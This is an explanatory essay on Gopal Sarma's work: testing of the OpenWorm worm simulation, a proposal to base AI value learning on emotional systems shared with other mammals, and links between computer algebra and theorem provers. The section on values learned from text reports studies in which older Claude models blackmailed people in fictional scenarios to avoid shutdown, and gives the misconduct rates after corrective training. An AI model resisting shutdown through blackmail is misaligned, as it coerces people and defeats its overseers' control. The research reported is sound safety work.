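# Gopal Sarma on mammalian value systems and formal methods for AI safety

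## Sarma's background and his work on testing scientific software, 2015–2016

Gopal P. Sarma is a researcher in computational biology who also wrote a few papers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) between 2016 and 2018. He was at Emory University School of Medicine in Atlanta during those years, and OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate a roundworm on a computer, lists him among its senior contributors. He and his co-authors propose that an AI system learning what people value should start from the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, and that scientists should first repeat the most important studies behind that idea. They also suggest that connecting algebra software to proof-checking software would be a practical safety project. The papers are proposals and surveys, and none reports an experiment on an AI system.

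Sarma wrote most of this work with Nick J. Hay, and some of it also with Adam Safron. When the three set out a joint research agenda in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* in November 2018, Hay worked at Vicarious AI in San Francisco and Safron in the psychology department of Northwestern University. In his writing on both biology and AI, Sarma is concerned with whether other scientists can rely on published findings. In *Integrative biological simulation praxis*, Sarma and Faundez (2017) argued that biologists had not yet developed the habits of curating data and models that large simulations need, and that these habits would also help to make research reproducible. Two months later, in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) extended this concern to the neuroscience and psychology of human values.

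The AI safety papers address value alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals compatible with human values. Sarma and colleagues open their 2018 paper with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. A very capable system could therefore pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively.

Before he worked on AI safety, Sarma studied how the builders of a large scientific simulation can tell whether their software is right. His article on the subject, written with five OpenWorm colleagues and first posted in August 2015, is about testing. It does not discuss AI safety or formal verification, which is the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. Sarma's later proposals do rely on formal verification.

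### Testing, formal verification and validation

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. In *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015) give the example of a test that calls a multiplication function with 3 and 5 and compares the answer with the sum of five 3s. If the two agree, the function gave the right answer for that pair of numbers. A function that returned 15 for every input would also pass, so programmers write many tests and pay particular attention to unusual inputs, such as an empty list.

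In formal verification, the programmer states precisely what the software should do on every input, not just on chosen ones, and then proves that it does so. For a sorting function, the statement might be that, for every finite list of numbers, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A proof of this covers infinitely many lists, which no set of tests could do. In their later paper *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Sarma and Hay wrote about software that checks such proofs.

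However, the proof doesn't establish that the specification is right. Suppose the programmer forgets the second half of the statement and asks only for ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. One could prove this useless function correct for every possible input, and a computer could check the proof without finding a mistake. Only somebody who compared the specification with what people wanted from a sorting function would notice the omission. The omission is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe a unit test for sorting that checks only whether each element is less than or equal to the next one, and the empty-list function would pass it. They also suggest comparing a new sorting function with a trusted one, which would expose the fault.

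Validation compares a scientific model with the world. A program may solve the equations for a nerve cell perfectly while the equations misdescribe the cell, and finding this out requires measurements of real cells. The meaning of "verification" varies. Sarma and colleagues use "verification tests" for ordinary unit tests, which involve no proof. *Model testing*, a chapter of an online introduction to whole-cell modelling, treats unit testing and formal verification as separate methods, but also uses "verifying" a model to mean showing that it correctly predicts the outcome of a new experiment.

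### Four kinds of test in OpenWorm

OpenWorm began in 2011. In *OpenWorm*, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe the project's mission as building the first detailed biophysical simulation of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm whose hermaphrodite form has only 302 neurons. By the time the testing article appeared, more than fifty contributors from sixteen countries had written hundreds of thousands of lines of code across more than forty-five repositories. The article draws its examples mainly from PyOpenWorm, a database of facts about the worm's anatomy, and ChannelWorm, a collection of data and models for ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane.

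The first of the article's four categories is ordinary verification tests, which are not specific to biology. They check, for instance, that a database loads and that a function produces the right error message when it receives bad input. Sarma and colleagues illustrate them with a specification for a sorting function. It should put numbers in ascending order and strings in lexicographic order, and return an empty list unchanged. If the input is not a list, or is a list of neither numbers nor strings, the function should produce a fixed error message. Each requirement then gets its own test. The article recommends test-driven development, in which programmers write the specification and the tests before the software, partly because this forces them to decide what they want.

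Data integrity tests check the records in the database. Every fact in PyOpenWorm must have a piece of evidence attached to it, normally a DOI, which is a permanent identifier for a research paper. The code in the article requests the web address for each evidence record and accepts the record only if the server returns the standard code for a page that has loaded. One dead or missing link makes the whole test fail. This check is useful for a database that many volunteers fill in by hand, but it only establishes that the link works. A curator must still read the paper to find out whether it supports the fact.

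Biological integrity tests compare stored values with established knowledge. One test retrieves the worm's network of neurons and checks that it contains exactly 302 distinct neurons. Another checks that the neuron AVAL has 90 chemical synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals by releasing chemicals. A programmer copied both expected numbers into the tests from the scientific literature. If anatomists revised the count for AVAL, the test would reject a corrected database until someone updated the test.

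Model validation tests deal with models that change over time, where a single stored number is not enough. The article's example tests the ChannelWorm model of EGL-19, a calcium channel. Experimenters characterise such a channel by applying a series of voltages and recording the current at each, which gives a current-voltage curve. The test retrieves the measured points from a figure in a published paper and compares the model's peak currents with those of the real channel. The model failed, and Sarma and colleagues print the two mismatched curves to show what a developer would see. They explain that fixing such a failure may require new parameter values or, sometimes, a substantial revision of the model.

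### From a graded match to a pass or fail

No model of a living cell will reproduce a measured curve exactly, so a test that required an exact match would always fail. OpenWorm avoids this problem by using a Python package called SciUnit. Richard Gerkin, one of the article's two senior authors, had helped to develop the idea earlier. In *Collaborative infrastructure for test-driven scientific model validation*, Omar, Aldrich and Gerkin (2014) observed that scientists defend their models by argument and peer review, much as programmers review each other's code, but that programmers usually add unit tests. Three years after the preprint, Gerkin, Jarvis and Crook (2018) wrote in *Multiscale model validation with SciUnit* that formal tests of biological models against data were still rare.

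SciUnit works in two steps. A method named `judge` first runs the comparison and returns a number that measures how far the model departs from the data. Sarma and colleagues suggest the area between the two curves as one possible measure. In symbols this is

A = ∫ |I_model(V) − I_data(V)| dV,

where I is the current at voltage V. The area is zero if the curves coincide, and it grows as they move apart. The developer then chooses an acceptable range, for example all values of A up to some threshold t, and SciUnit converts the score into True if it lies within the range and False if it does not. The model test can then run in the same automatic suite as the tests of error messages and database links.

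A test's result depends heavily on the threshold and the measure of error, both of which people must choose. The threshold reflects a judgment about how much error is acceptable in the simulation, and the measure determines which errors count. A comparison of peak currents, for example, may not detect that a model reaches the right peak at the wrong speed. Converting the score to True or False also discards information, since a model that narrowly misses the threshold gets the same result as one that misses it by a wide margin. SciUnit records the score, the algorithm and the threshold for anyone who wants to examine a result, although the article does not give the threshold for EGL-19.

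SciUnit tests are also easier to reuse than the scripts that scientists often write for themselves. Such a script typically contains details of one particular model, such as which functions start the simulation and where the results are stored. As a result, the script is hard for a newcomer to understand, does not work for other models, and breaks when the model's code changes. A SciUnit test uses the same few standard commands for every model, such as one to run the simulation and one to retrieve the voltage across the cell membrane. Developers who supply those commands for a new model can reuse the existing tests.

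None of this helps where measurements are missing, as they mostly were for the worm. In their 2018 overview, Sarma and colleagues reported that direct electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so contributors had to base many models on related channels in other organisms. They also described how contributors traced published curves and used search algorithms to find parameter values that fitted them. Passing a test against the curve that supplied a model's parameters shows that the fitting worked, but is weak evidence that the model would predict a new experiment. *Model testing* therefore treats reproducing old results and predicting new ones as two stages.

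### Test coverage and errors in the tests

Whenever a contributor submitted a change to OpenWorm, an online service automatically rebuilt the project from scratch and ran the whole test suite, and the project rejected the change if a test failed. Because the developers often wrote tests before the code or data that would satisfy them, they could mark a test as an expected failure or skip it temporarily. The share of tests that passed served as a measure of progress. Sarma and colleagues warn against tests that are too specific, since a test that requires a particular internal detail can block a good contribution.

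They also report that roughly 73% of PyOpenWorm's functions had a test, a percentage they call test coverage. They advise caution in reading this figure because there is no rigorous measure of what makes a test adequate. The caution is justified, since a function counts as covered even if its test is poor or wrong. They value the figure mainly because it helps identify neglected parts of the code and encourages contributors to write tests, as they see it drop when they add code without them.

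The article contains an example of this, apparently by accident. Its second code listing gives five tests for the sorting function. The number test is meant to shuffle the numbers from 0 to 99,999, pass the shuffled list to the function and compare the result with the original order. It stores what Python's `random.shuffle` returns, but that command rearranges the existing list and returns `None`, Python's special value for "nothing". The test therefore passes `None` to the sorting function. Since `None` is not a list, the specification requires the function to respond with an error message, so a correct function fails the test. (In Python 3 the code fails even earlier, because a range of numbers is no longer a list and `random.shuffle` cannot rearrange it.) Programmers make this mistake quite often. In *random shuffle list becomes none*, a question on a programming forum, Mr Mystery Guest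 made it with a list of nine numbers.

The string test has the same fault and a second, worse one. It reads a dictionary file and gives the list of words a second name, which is supposed to preserve the correct order for the comparison. In Python a second name does not create a copy, so shuffling the input also shuffles the list used to check the result. If a programmer repaired only the first fault, by shuffling the words on a separate line and then passing them to the function, a function that did nothing would pass, because the test would compare the shuffled list with itself. A function that returned a new, properly sorted list would fail.

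The two tests of error messages are wrong because the programmer ended the expected message with a full stop, which the message in the specification doesn't have. A sorting function written exactly to the specification would pass only one of the five tests, the one for the empty list.

The listing is a teaching example, not part of OpenWorm's own code, and anyone who ran it against a working function would see the failures at once. A test that accepts wrong code is more dangerous, because it gives no sign that anything is amiss. The half-repaired string test would do this, as does the check that looks only for ascending order. The journal *F1000Research*, which invites reviews after publication, published the article on 10 August 2016. This version, Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2016), *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, repeats the listing, errors included. Two reviewers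 approved it and a third approved it with reservations.

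## "Mammalian Value Systems," 2016–2017: starting from emotions shared with other mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma's first paper on AI safety, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest that before observing any people, a machine should assume they have the emotional drives of a mammal, then work out the rest by watching them. They posted the paper in July 2016 and revised it in May 2017. The published version appeared in the journal *Informatica* (Sarma and Hay, 2017).

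### Why a machine that learns values needs a starting point

The argument begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals can vary independently. If a machine can reason as well as a person, it doesn't follow that its goals match human goals or oppose them. Sarma and Hay add that a system's methods must still suit its task. For example, software that finds a family's most memorable moments among its photographs needs computer vision, not computer algebra.

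Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that cleans, monitors the security system and cooks. It correctly infers that the family's pet is nutritious but does not recognise that the family loves the animal, and serves it for dinner. The cause is an omission by the designers, not malice. The omission is hard to repair because people eat some animals and love others, and on a farm the same animal may be both companion and food. Sarma and Hay concede that odd behaviour in other tasks would probably give some warning.

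Sarma and Hay distinguish anthropomorphic bias from anthropomorphic design. Anthropomorphic bias is the common mistake of expecting an AI system to resemble a human being by default, usually a malevolent one from a Hollywood thriller. Anthropomorphic design means deliberately building a particular AI system with structures in common with the human mind, which they think value alignment may require. The two positions are consistent, because someone who believes that machines will not resemble us by accident has more reason to consider building one that does.

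Sarma and Hay think it too risky for the designers to write human values into the robot by hand, since those values are complicated and often contradictory, and a very capable system would magnify a small mistake. They prefer a system that infers values from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one family of methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the machine observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

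Sarma and Hay summarise the approach with three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, and it has no innate desire to protect itself. It is initially uncertain about what those values are, and may never become certain. It learns about them by observing the choices people make. Sarma and Hay expect a sufficiently capable machine to draw these inferences more accurately than programmers could, and compare this to trusting a computer with arithmetic. The comparison is weak because there is no agreed standard for judging whether a list of somebody's values is correct, as there is for a sum.

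A machine that learns in this way has to begin somewhere. In Bayesian terms, its belief after seeing some behaviour is

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R),

where R is a candidate reward function and P(R) is the prior, the probability that the machine gives to R before it sees any evidence. Sarma and Hay's proposal concerns the prior. They argue that a more accurate one would let the machine learn from fewer examples and therefore do less damage while it is still learning.

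### The seven emotional systems

To find such a prior, Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. Mammalian values are motivations that come from emotional systems that all mammals share. If much of the variety in human values comes from cognition and history, the machine's initial goals could be far simpler than a survey of human society would suggest.

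They take their list of emotional systems from *The Archaeology of Mind* (2012) by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven. Panksepp was the neuroscientist most closely associated with affective neuroscience, the study of emotions through the brain circuits that produce them. The names of brain systems are in capitals in the table to distinguish them from the everyday words.

| System | What it does | Main brain regions |
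|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and the search for food or safety; enables the other systems | Dopamine pathways linked to the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Directs the animal against a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| FEAR | Makes the animal freeze at first, and later flee | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal grey |
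| LUST | Drives courtship and reproduction | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes distress at separation, which drives animals to seek company | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Builds social bonds and teaches young animals survival skills | Midline thalamus, though researchers have located this system less precisely |

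Nearly all these regions lie beneath the cortex, though the anterior cingulate is part of it. Panksepp and Biven hold that the circuits beneath the cortex follow the same basic plan in every mammal, a claim that other neuroscientists dispute. Species differ more in the cortex, which Sarma and Hay associate with cognition. Sarma and Hay therefore imagine an artificial system that takes the place of the human cortex and is built on the same emotional base.

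Readers who discussed the paper online complained, fairly, that it explained mammalian values but only labeled everything else "cognition" and "culture". Promise-keeping, privacy and the rule of law are among the values it leaves unexplained, and nobody could derive them from the table. It is also unclear how many of these other values Sarma and Hay would want to keep. They think an AI system might acquire cultural values without anyone programming them in, but that some values might lose their purpose, as the norms of a war zone do when a family escapes to a peaceful country. They do not discuss who would decide that a value had lost its purpose.

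The same readers could see no clear next step, but Sarma and Hay propose one in a footnote to the paper. They suggest applying IRL to large collections of video and comparing the goals it infers for humans with those it infers for other mammals and for non-mammals. If their thesis is right, the inferred human goals should have more in common with a dog's than with a lizard's. Another suggestion from the online discussion was to start from survival and reproduction, which are simpler than seven emotional systems. But the emotional systems are closer to what motivates people. Natural selection produced drives that tended to help our ancestors reproduce, without making reproduction itself everyone's goal, as the use of contraception shows.

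### Conflicts of value and conflicts of position

People disagree, so a machine that serves all of them needs some way to handle conflict. Sarma and Hay borrow a distinction from negotiation theory between a position, which is what someone asks for, and the value behind the request. For example, two friends choosing a restaurant might take incompatible positions, with one asking for Indian food and the other for Italian. But if the first likes spicy food and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would please them both. Sarma and Hay suggest that many apparent conflicts of value, including those between cultures, might be conflicts of position that a more capable intelligence could resolve.

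This is plausible for some disputes, but people can also come into conflict because they have the same value. If two siblings both want the last slice of cake, understanding their motives better won't resolve the conflict. Sarma and Hay include territoriality among the emotions that humans share with other animals, and two territorial animals fight over a piece of land because both are territorial. A common mammalian inheritance therefore doesn't show that human values are reconcilable. Reconciling them also depends on whether there is enough of what people want, and on whether they want things, such as status, that one person can gain only at another's expense.

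### How much a good prior is worth

Sarma and Hay do not give a formal prior or calculate its benefits. The following illustration, which is not from their paper, returns to the household robot. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the family values its animal as a companion and that the family is raising it for food. Each time the robot looks, it has a 0.9 probability of seeing someone feed the animal by hand if the animal is a companion, and a 0.6 probability if it is food. Each feeding then multiplies the odds in favour of "companion" by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After n feedings,

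odds = prior odds × 1.5ⁿ.

The robot must be 99% confident before it acts, which means odds of 99 to 1. It needs 12 feedings if it starts at 50%, 6 if it starts at 90%, and 17 if it starts at 10%. The better its prior, the less evidence it needs. A robot that gave "companion" a prior probability of zero would never change its mind.

The benefit of a good prior depends on how informative the evidence is. Suppose the robot instead finds the animal asleep on somebody's bed, which has probability 0.9 if the animal is a companion and 0.1 if it is food. Each such observation multiplies the odds by 9, so the robot needs two observations from a prior of 90%, three from 50% and four from 10%. The prior matters much less here. It matters most when behaviour is ambiguous or the robot can observe very little before it has to act.

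It is less obvious which of these priors the seven systems would supply. CARE makes affection for an animal possible, and Sarma and Hay mention the strong bonds that people form with other mammals. But mammals also eat other mammals, and SEEKING includes the search for food. The emotional systems give the robot good reason to consider that the family might love the animal, but the robot has to know something about the family's culture to learn that they love their dog and eat their pigs.

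### What behaviour cannot reveal

The illustration also assumes that the family acts sensibly on its values. The figures 0.9 and 0.6 describe how people with each goal would behave, and they would be different for a family that systematically acted against its own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone cannot settle whether people act sensibly on their values. They posted the result in December 2017, too late for Sarma and Hay to respond to it.

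Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observed behaviour is p(R). They then define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If one reverses the reward as well, the two reversals cancel:

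(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

For example, suppose one family wants its dog to be well fed and chooses the action that best achieves this, so it feeds the dog. Another family wants its dog to starve but always chooses the action that is worst by its own standards, so it also feeds the dog. The two families would behave identically in every situation, so the robot could never learn from watching them which one it lived with.

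The second family is about as simple as the first, since a program that describes it needs only two extra minus signs, so it can't be dismissed as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct accounts that are simpler than any sensible one. In one, the person wants nothing and just has a planner that produces the observed actions. In another, the person's only desire in each situation is to do whatever they actually do. A realistic account must record how strong each of the person's biases is, which takes a lot of information, so someone who prefers simpler accounts would tend to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate accounts are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the realistic account is more complex.

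They conclude that any system that infers preferences needs "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about people's rewards or planning that the system cannot learn from observation. A mammalian prior could be one of these. The two dog-owning families behave the same way, so the robot's relative confidence in the two accounts always equals the ratio of its priors. If the prior makes affection for a dog much more likely than a wish to starve it, the robot will favour the sensible account. The robot would also favour that account over the one in which people want nothing.

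This gives Sarma and Hay's proposal a stronger justification than the one they gave, since the prior would supply something that no amount of data could replace. Relying on the prior in this way is also riskier, because when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, nothing the robot observes can correct a bad prior. In the feeding example, the robot could correct a bad prior with five extra observations.

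The prior is also only part of what the robot needs, because a list of drives describes a person's rewards but not the planner that turns them into actions. Someone who gambles every night might be satisfying a desire for exploration, which SEEKING would explain, or might hate gambling and be unable to stop. The prior is consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, the robot needs a theory of how people fail to act on their own values, which the seven systems do not provide.

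Information about what happens inside a person may help show what that person wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him, judge from his confident play that he has the better cards, and call so that he can win. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether it relied on her cards or on Bob's behaviour. Affective neuroscientists attempt something similar with brain circuits. This is a reason to base a prior on neuroscience as well as on animal behaviour, provided that researchers can establish what activity in a given circuit means, since labels such as RAGE are ones they assign themselves.

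### Drives that nobody would endorse

RAGE raises a separate problem because people often regret what they do in anger, and few would want a powerful machine to help them act on it. Sarma and Hay state that mammalian values are not the same as human values, but they do not explain how a machine should decide which drives to serve.

The difficulty arises partly because Sarma and Hay use the seven systems in two ways. In some passages the systems are a prior about people. A machine with no concept of anger would badly misunderstand a family quarrel, so RAGE clearly belongs in its model of human beings. Elsewhere they describe the machine's own motivation as mammalian values combined with AI cognition. This seems to conflict with the first principle they take from Russell, which says a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself, because the FEAR system leads an animal to do so. The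 proposal is easier to defend if the seven systems are part of the machine's model of people but not of its own motivation.

Which drives deserve support is a question for moral philosophy. Sarma and Hay think AI safety is too young a field to choose between their approach and one based on ethical theory. They also consider the choice a false dichotomy, since some researchers already study the brain processes behind moral judgement, and they expect a hybrid to emerge. They may be right, but neuroscience can describe how people reach moral verdicts without establishing which ones are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point when they compare their theorem to Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

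### Values learned from text

Sarma and Hay illustrate their account of mammalian values with a thought experiment. An AI system with a mammalian core studies all digitised literature and cinema, along with world events as people report them online. Its simple initial values gradually come to reflect the finer points of human society.

Developers now build language models in a different order. A model first learns to predict text, picking up human concepts and values along the way, without an emotional core designed by engineers. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has found that such assistants appear to behave in human-like ways by default. This does not contradict Sarma and Hay's warning about anthropomorphic bias, which concerned arbitrary AI systems rather than systems trained on human writing. Some of the human-likeness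 is also deliberate. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it intends Claude to have, suggests that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable.

Models seem to fall back on what they absorbed from text when later training leaves gaps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for instance to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, and that the models relied on expectations about AI characters that they had probably learned from science fiction. The researchers then trained a model on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate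 experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Their other experiments show that a model may learn little from good behaviour alone. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A refusal, like feeding a dog, can have many different motives, and an explanation helps narrow them down. In IRL as Sarma and Hay describe it, the machine mostly learns without such explanations.

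*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides an even closer parallel to the role of a prior. It showed that two models could go through identical fine-tuning and adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. Those documents determined how the models generalised from the same fine-tuning data.

These results support Sarma and Hay's general claim that a learner's starting point matters. They do not test whether the starting point should be mammalian, since none of the models had anything like the seven systems built in. The models may have acquired a mammalian prior indirectly, because human writing is full of fear, grief and affection. If so, designers can get the benefit from text without modelling the brain circuits.

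The closest this work comes to designing emotions is a set of about 12,000 stories that Kutasov and colleagues generated to portray good mental health. The characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes their feelings. Adding these stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content was responsible, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

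Values acquired in training also do not reliably carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic increasingly focuses on inspecting models' internal activity directly, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. As with Alice at the poker table, an observer who sees only these systems' actions may not be able to tell why they acted as they did.

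## Computer algebra, theorem provers and AI that answers questions, 2017 to 2026

A household robot that learns values from behaviour can do harm while it is still learning. Some AI safety researchers hoped to postpone this problem by building a system that only answers questions, usually called an Oracle AI. It could affect the world only through its user, and it might help researchers design safe systems that act on their own. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay point out that "oracle" can also mean a domain-specific oracle, a component that a larger AI system queries for one kind of task, such as mathematics. The larger system could be a robot that uses algebra software to solve equations, so it need not be an Oracle AI.

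Sarma and Hay limit themselves to oracles for mathematics. They do not claim to solve the problem of a very capable Oracle AI that might manipulate the people who rely on its answers. They had considered the question-answering systems of the day but found them too different from one another to study together. IBM's original Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, predated the main advances in deep learning. Search engines used newer machine learning to fill their panels of facts, while Wolfram Alpha drew on curated, structured data.

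Algebra software had a longer history and a clearer task, and experts had already described its faults. This let Sarma and Hay suggest projects that students could begin at once. For example, an undergraduate might work out which algorithms people use most and then estimate what it would take to write certified versions of them.

Sarma and Hay argue that flawed components are a safety risk because a larger system can pass on their errors or exploit them. A wrong formula early in an engineering design may be costly and hard to trace. A deceptive system might also use known faults to produce answers that are hard to verify. Sound components would reduce both risks. Sarma and Hay do not propose to prove that an AI system has good values, and a system with flawless algebra could still pursue a terrible goal. Their argument is more convincing about accidents than about deception, since a machine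 clever enough to deceive people would probably have easier ways to do it than exploiting a bug in an integration routine.

### Three calculations

A computer algebra system (CAS), such as Mathematica or Maple, manipulates formulas symbolically, for example by expanding, factorising, differentiating or solving them. An interactive theorem prover (ITP), such as Isabelle or Lean, checks each step of proofs that people or programs write in it. A CAS is fast and usually right, while an ITP accepts only what follows from its axioms. In 2017, proving something in an ITP was often harder than proving it on paper.

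Sarma and Hay borrow an example from an earlier project that combined Isabelle with Maple. The claim is that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 5. Isabelle sets up a proof by induction. In the first case, n = 5, both sides equal 3,125. Isabelle must then show that if the claim holds for some x ≥ 5, it also holds for x + 1. Maple supplies the algebra:

(x + 1)⁵ = x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 10x³ + 10x² + 5x + 1.

The original proof finishes with general laws about inequalities between sums and products, and with more calls to Maple to compare particular numbers. A person can finish more quickly by taking out a factor of x⁵. Since x is at least 5, 1/x is at most 0.2, so

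(x + 1)⁵ = x⁵(1 + 1/x)⁵ ≤ 1.2⁵ × x⁵ ≈ 2.49x⁵ < 5x⁵ ≤ 5 × 5ˣ = 5ˣ⁺¹.

The last inequality uses the assumption that x⁵ ≤ 5ˣ.

According to Sarma and Hay, neither system could solve this problem alone, because Maple could not do induction and provers were poor at simplifying formulas. They probably overstate the provers' weakness. *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover* (Kaliszyk and Wiedijk, 2007) had already described a small computer algebra system inside the prover HOL Light that could expand an expression containing (y + x)².

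The other two examples show why a prover should not simply accept what a CAS tells it. In one, a solver returns x = 1 for an equation that is undefined at that value. Ballarin and Paulson (1999), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Extending Provers by Computer Algebra*, had explained this fault with the equation

(x − 1)² / (x² − 1) = 0.

The denominator is (x − 1)(x + 1), so cancelling leaves (x − 1)/(x + 1), which is zero only at x = 1. But the original expression is 0/0 there, so the equation has no solution. The software cancels x − 1 because it treats x as a symbol, and x − 1 is not the zero polynomial. The solver then treats x as an unknown number, which could be 1.

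The theorem prover Isabelle defines any number divided by zero as zero. Under that rule, x = 1 solves the equation, and so does x = −1, where the left side is 4/0. The equation has no solutions in ordinary mathematics, but the faulty solver gives one and Isabelle's rule gives two. *Semantics of Division for Polynomial Solvers* (2024) explains why computer algebra should not adopt the rule, which adds spurious pieces to a problem's solutions and increases the computation needed to find them. Anyone who connects the two kinds of software has to reconcile the meanings of their formulas as well as the notation.

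The third example is the integral of xⁿ, which a CAS gives as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This is right unless n = −1, when the integral is ln x. Between the limits 1 and 2 the formula becomes

(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(n + 1).

At n = −0.99 this is about 0.696, close to ln 2 (about 0.693). At n = −1 it is 0/0, so a user gets the right answer by substituting −1 before integrating, but not after. Specialists call this the specialisation problem. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's system prints essentially the same formula, but it requires n to be 0 or a positive whole number, which rules out −1.

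A user who sees 0/0 can at least tell that something is wrong, but Kaliszyk and Wiedijk also give a case in which Maple's wrong answer looked ordinary. They used Maple to integrate e^(−(x−1)²)/√x from zero to infinity in two ways. Substituting a number into Maple's general formula gave about 0.41, while calculating the integral numerically gave about 1.97. The smaller answer must be wrong, because the area under the curve between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 alone is more than 0.6.

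### Four ways to join the two kinds of software

Sarma and Hay take Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's classification of systems that combine a theorem prover with a computer algebra system. These systems differ mainly in how much the prover relies on the algebra system.

| Arrangement | Trust in the CAS | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A prover built on top of a CAS, such as Analytica or Theorema | High; the prover inherits the faults of the CAS | The two are better integrated, but no sounder |
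| A common language for exchanging formulas, such as OpenMath | Depends on whether the receiving system checks what it gets | Both systems must give each formula the same meaning |
| A bridge between two particular systems, such as Isabelle and Maple | Anything from complete trust to none | Developers must write a translation for each pair, and checking takes extra work |
| A CAS inside a prover, such as Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's | None; the prover proves every simplification | Developers must rebuild software that took many hundreds of person-years |

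Bridges vary the most. A prover may accept the CAS's answer as an axiom, which is quick but risky. Or it may prove the answer itself, either from scratch or guided by a record of the CAS's steps. Proving the answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. If a CAS factorises x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), the prover only has to multiply out the brackets, however the CAS found them. A claim that a polynomial has no factors is harder to check, because there is nothing to multiply out.

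Ballarin and Paulson thought checking every result was a waste of effort. They separated algorithms with published correctness proofs, such as those for factorisation, from ad hoc ones, such as the usual methods for definite integrals. They linked Isabelle to a small algebra library whose algorithms they could trace to the literature. This avoided systematic errors like the false solution x = 1, but they accepted that the library might contain ordinary bugs.

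*An Extensible Ad Hoc Interface between Lean and Mathematica* (Lewis, 2017) described a connection through which Lean, a newer prover, could also verify some of Mathematica's computations. Lewis (2021) presented a two-way version, in which Lean can use Mathematica's suggestions to search for a proof without assuming they are correct, and Mathematica users can explore Lean's library of mathematics.

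### Confidence labels and proof checking

If a prover relies on a CAS, the CAS is the less reliable of the two, and Sarma and Hay ask how much this should lower confidence in the result. They suggest that experts list the known weaknesses of each algebra algorithm. Whoever stores a proof could flag the steps that came from a CAS and give each a qualitative degree of confidence. Sarma and Hay would combine these labels into an overall estimate, and would have more confidence in a result that two independent systems agreed on.

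Isabelle could already do part of this in 1999. Ballarin and Paulson describe a feature, also called an "oracle", that admits an outside result without proof and records which later theorems depend on it. Sarma and Hay add a degree of confidence, which would tell a reader where to look first but may be hard to estimate well. They suggest trusting a result less if the CAS contributed early in the computation. An early error has more chances to spread, but a proof fails if any step it needs is false, wherever that step comes. Agreement between systems can also mislead. Ballarin and Paulson found that several algebra systems returned x = 1 for their equation, so a user who compared two of them might have become more confident in a wrong answer.

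If a proof has twenty flagged steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only about an 82% chance that all twenty are right. A proof checker avoids this problem by testing each step against the rules of logic, so the reliability of whoever proposed the step no longer matters. Sarma and Hay recognised this advantage and recommended research on checkers for combined systems. They noted that, in some areas of mathematics, such checkers might make it unnecessary to repair the CAS itself.

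### Language models that write proofs

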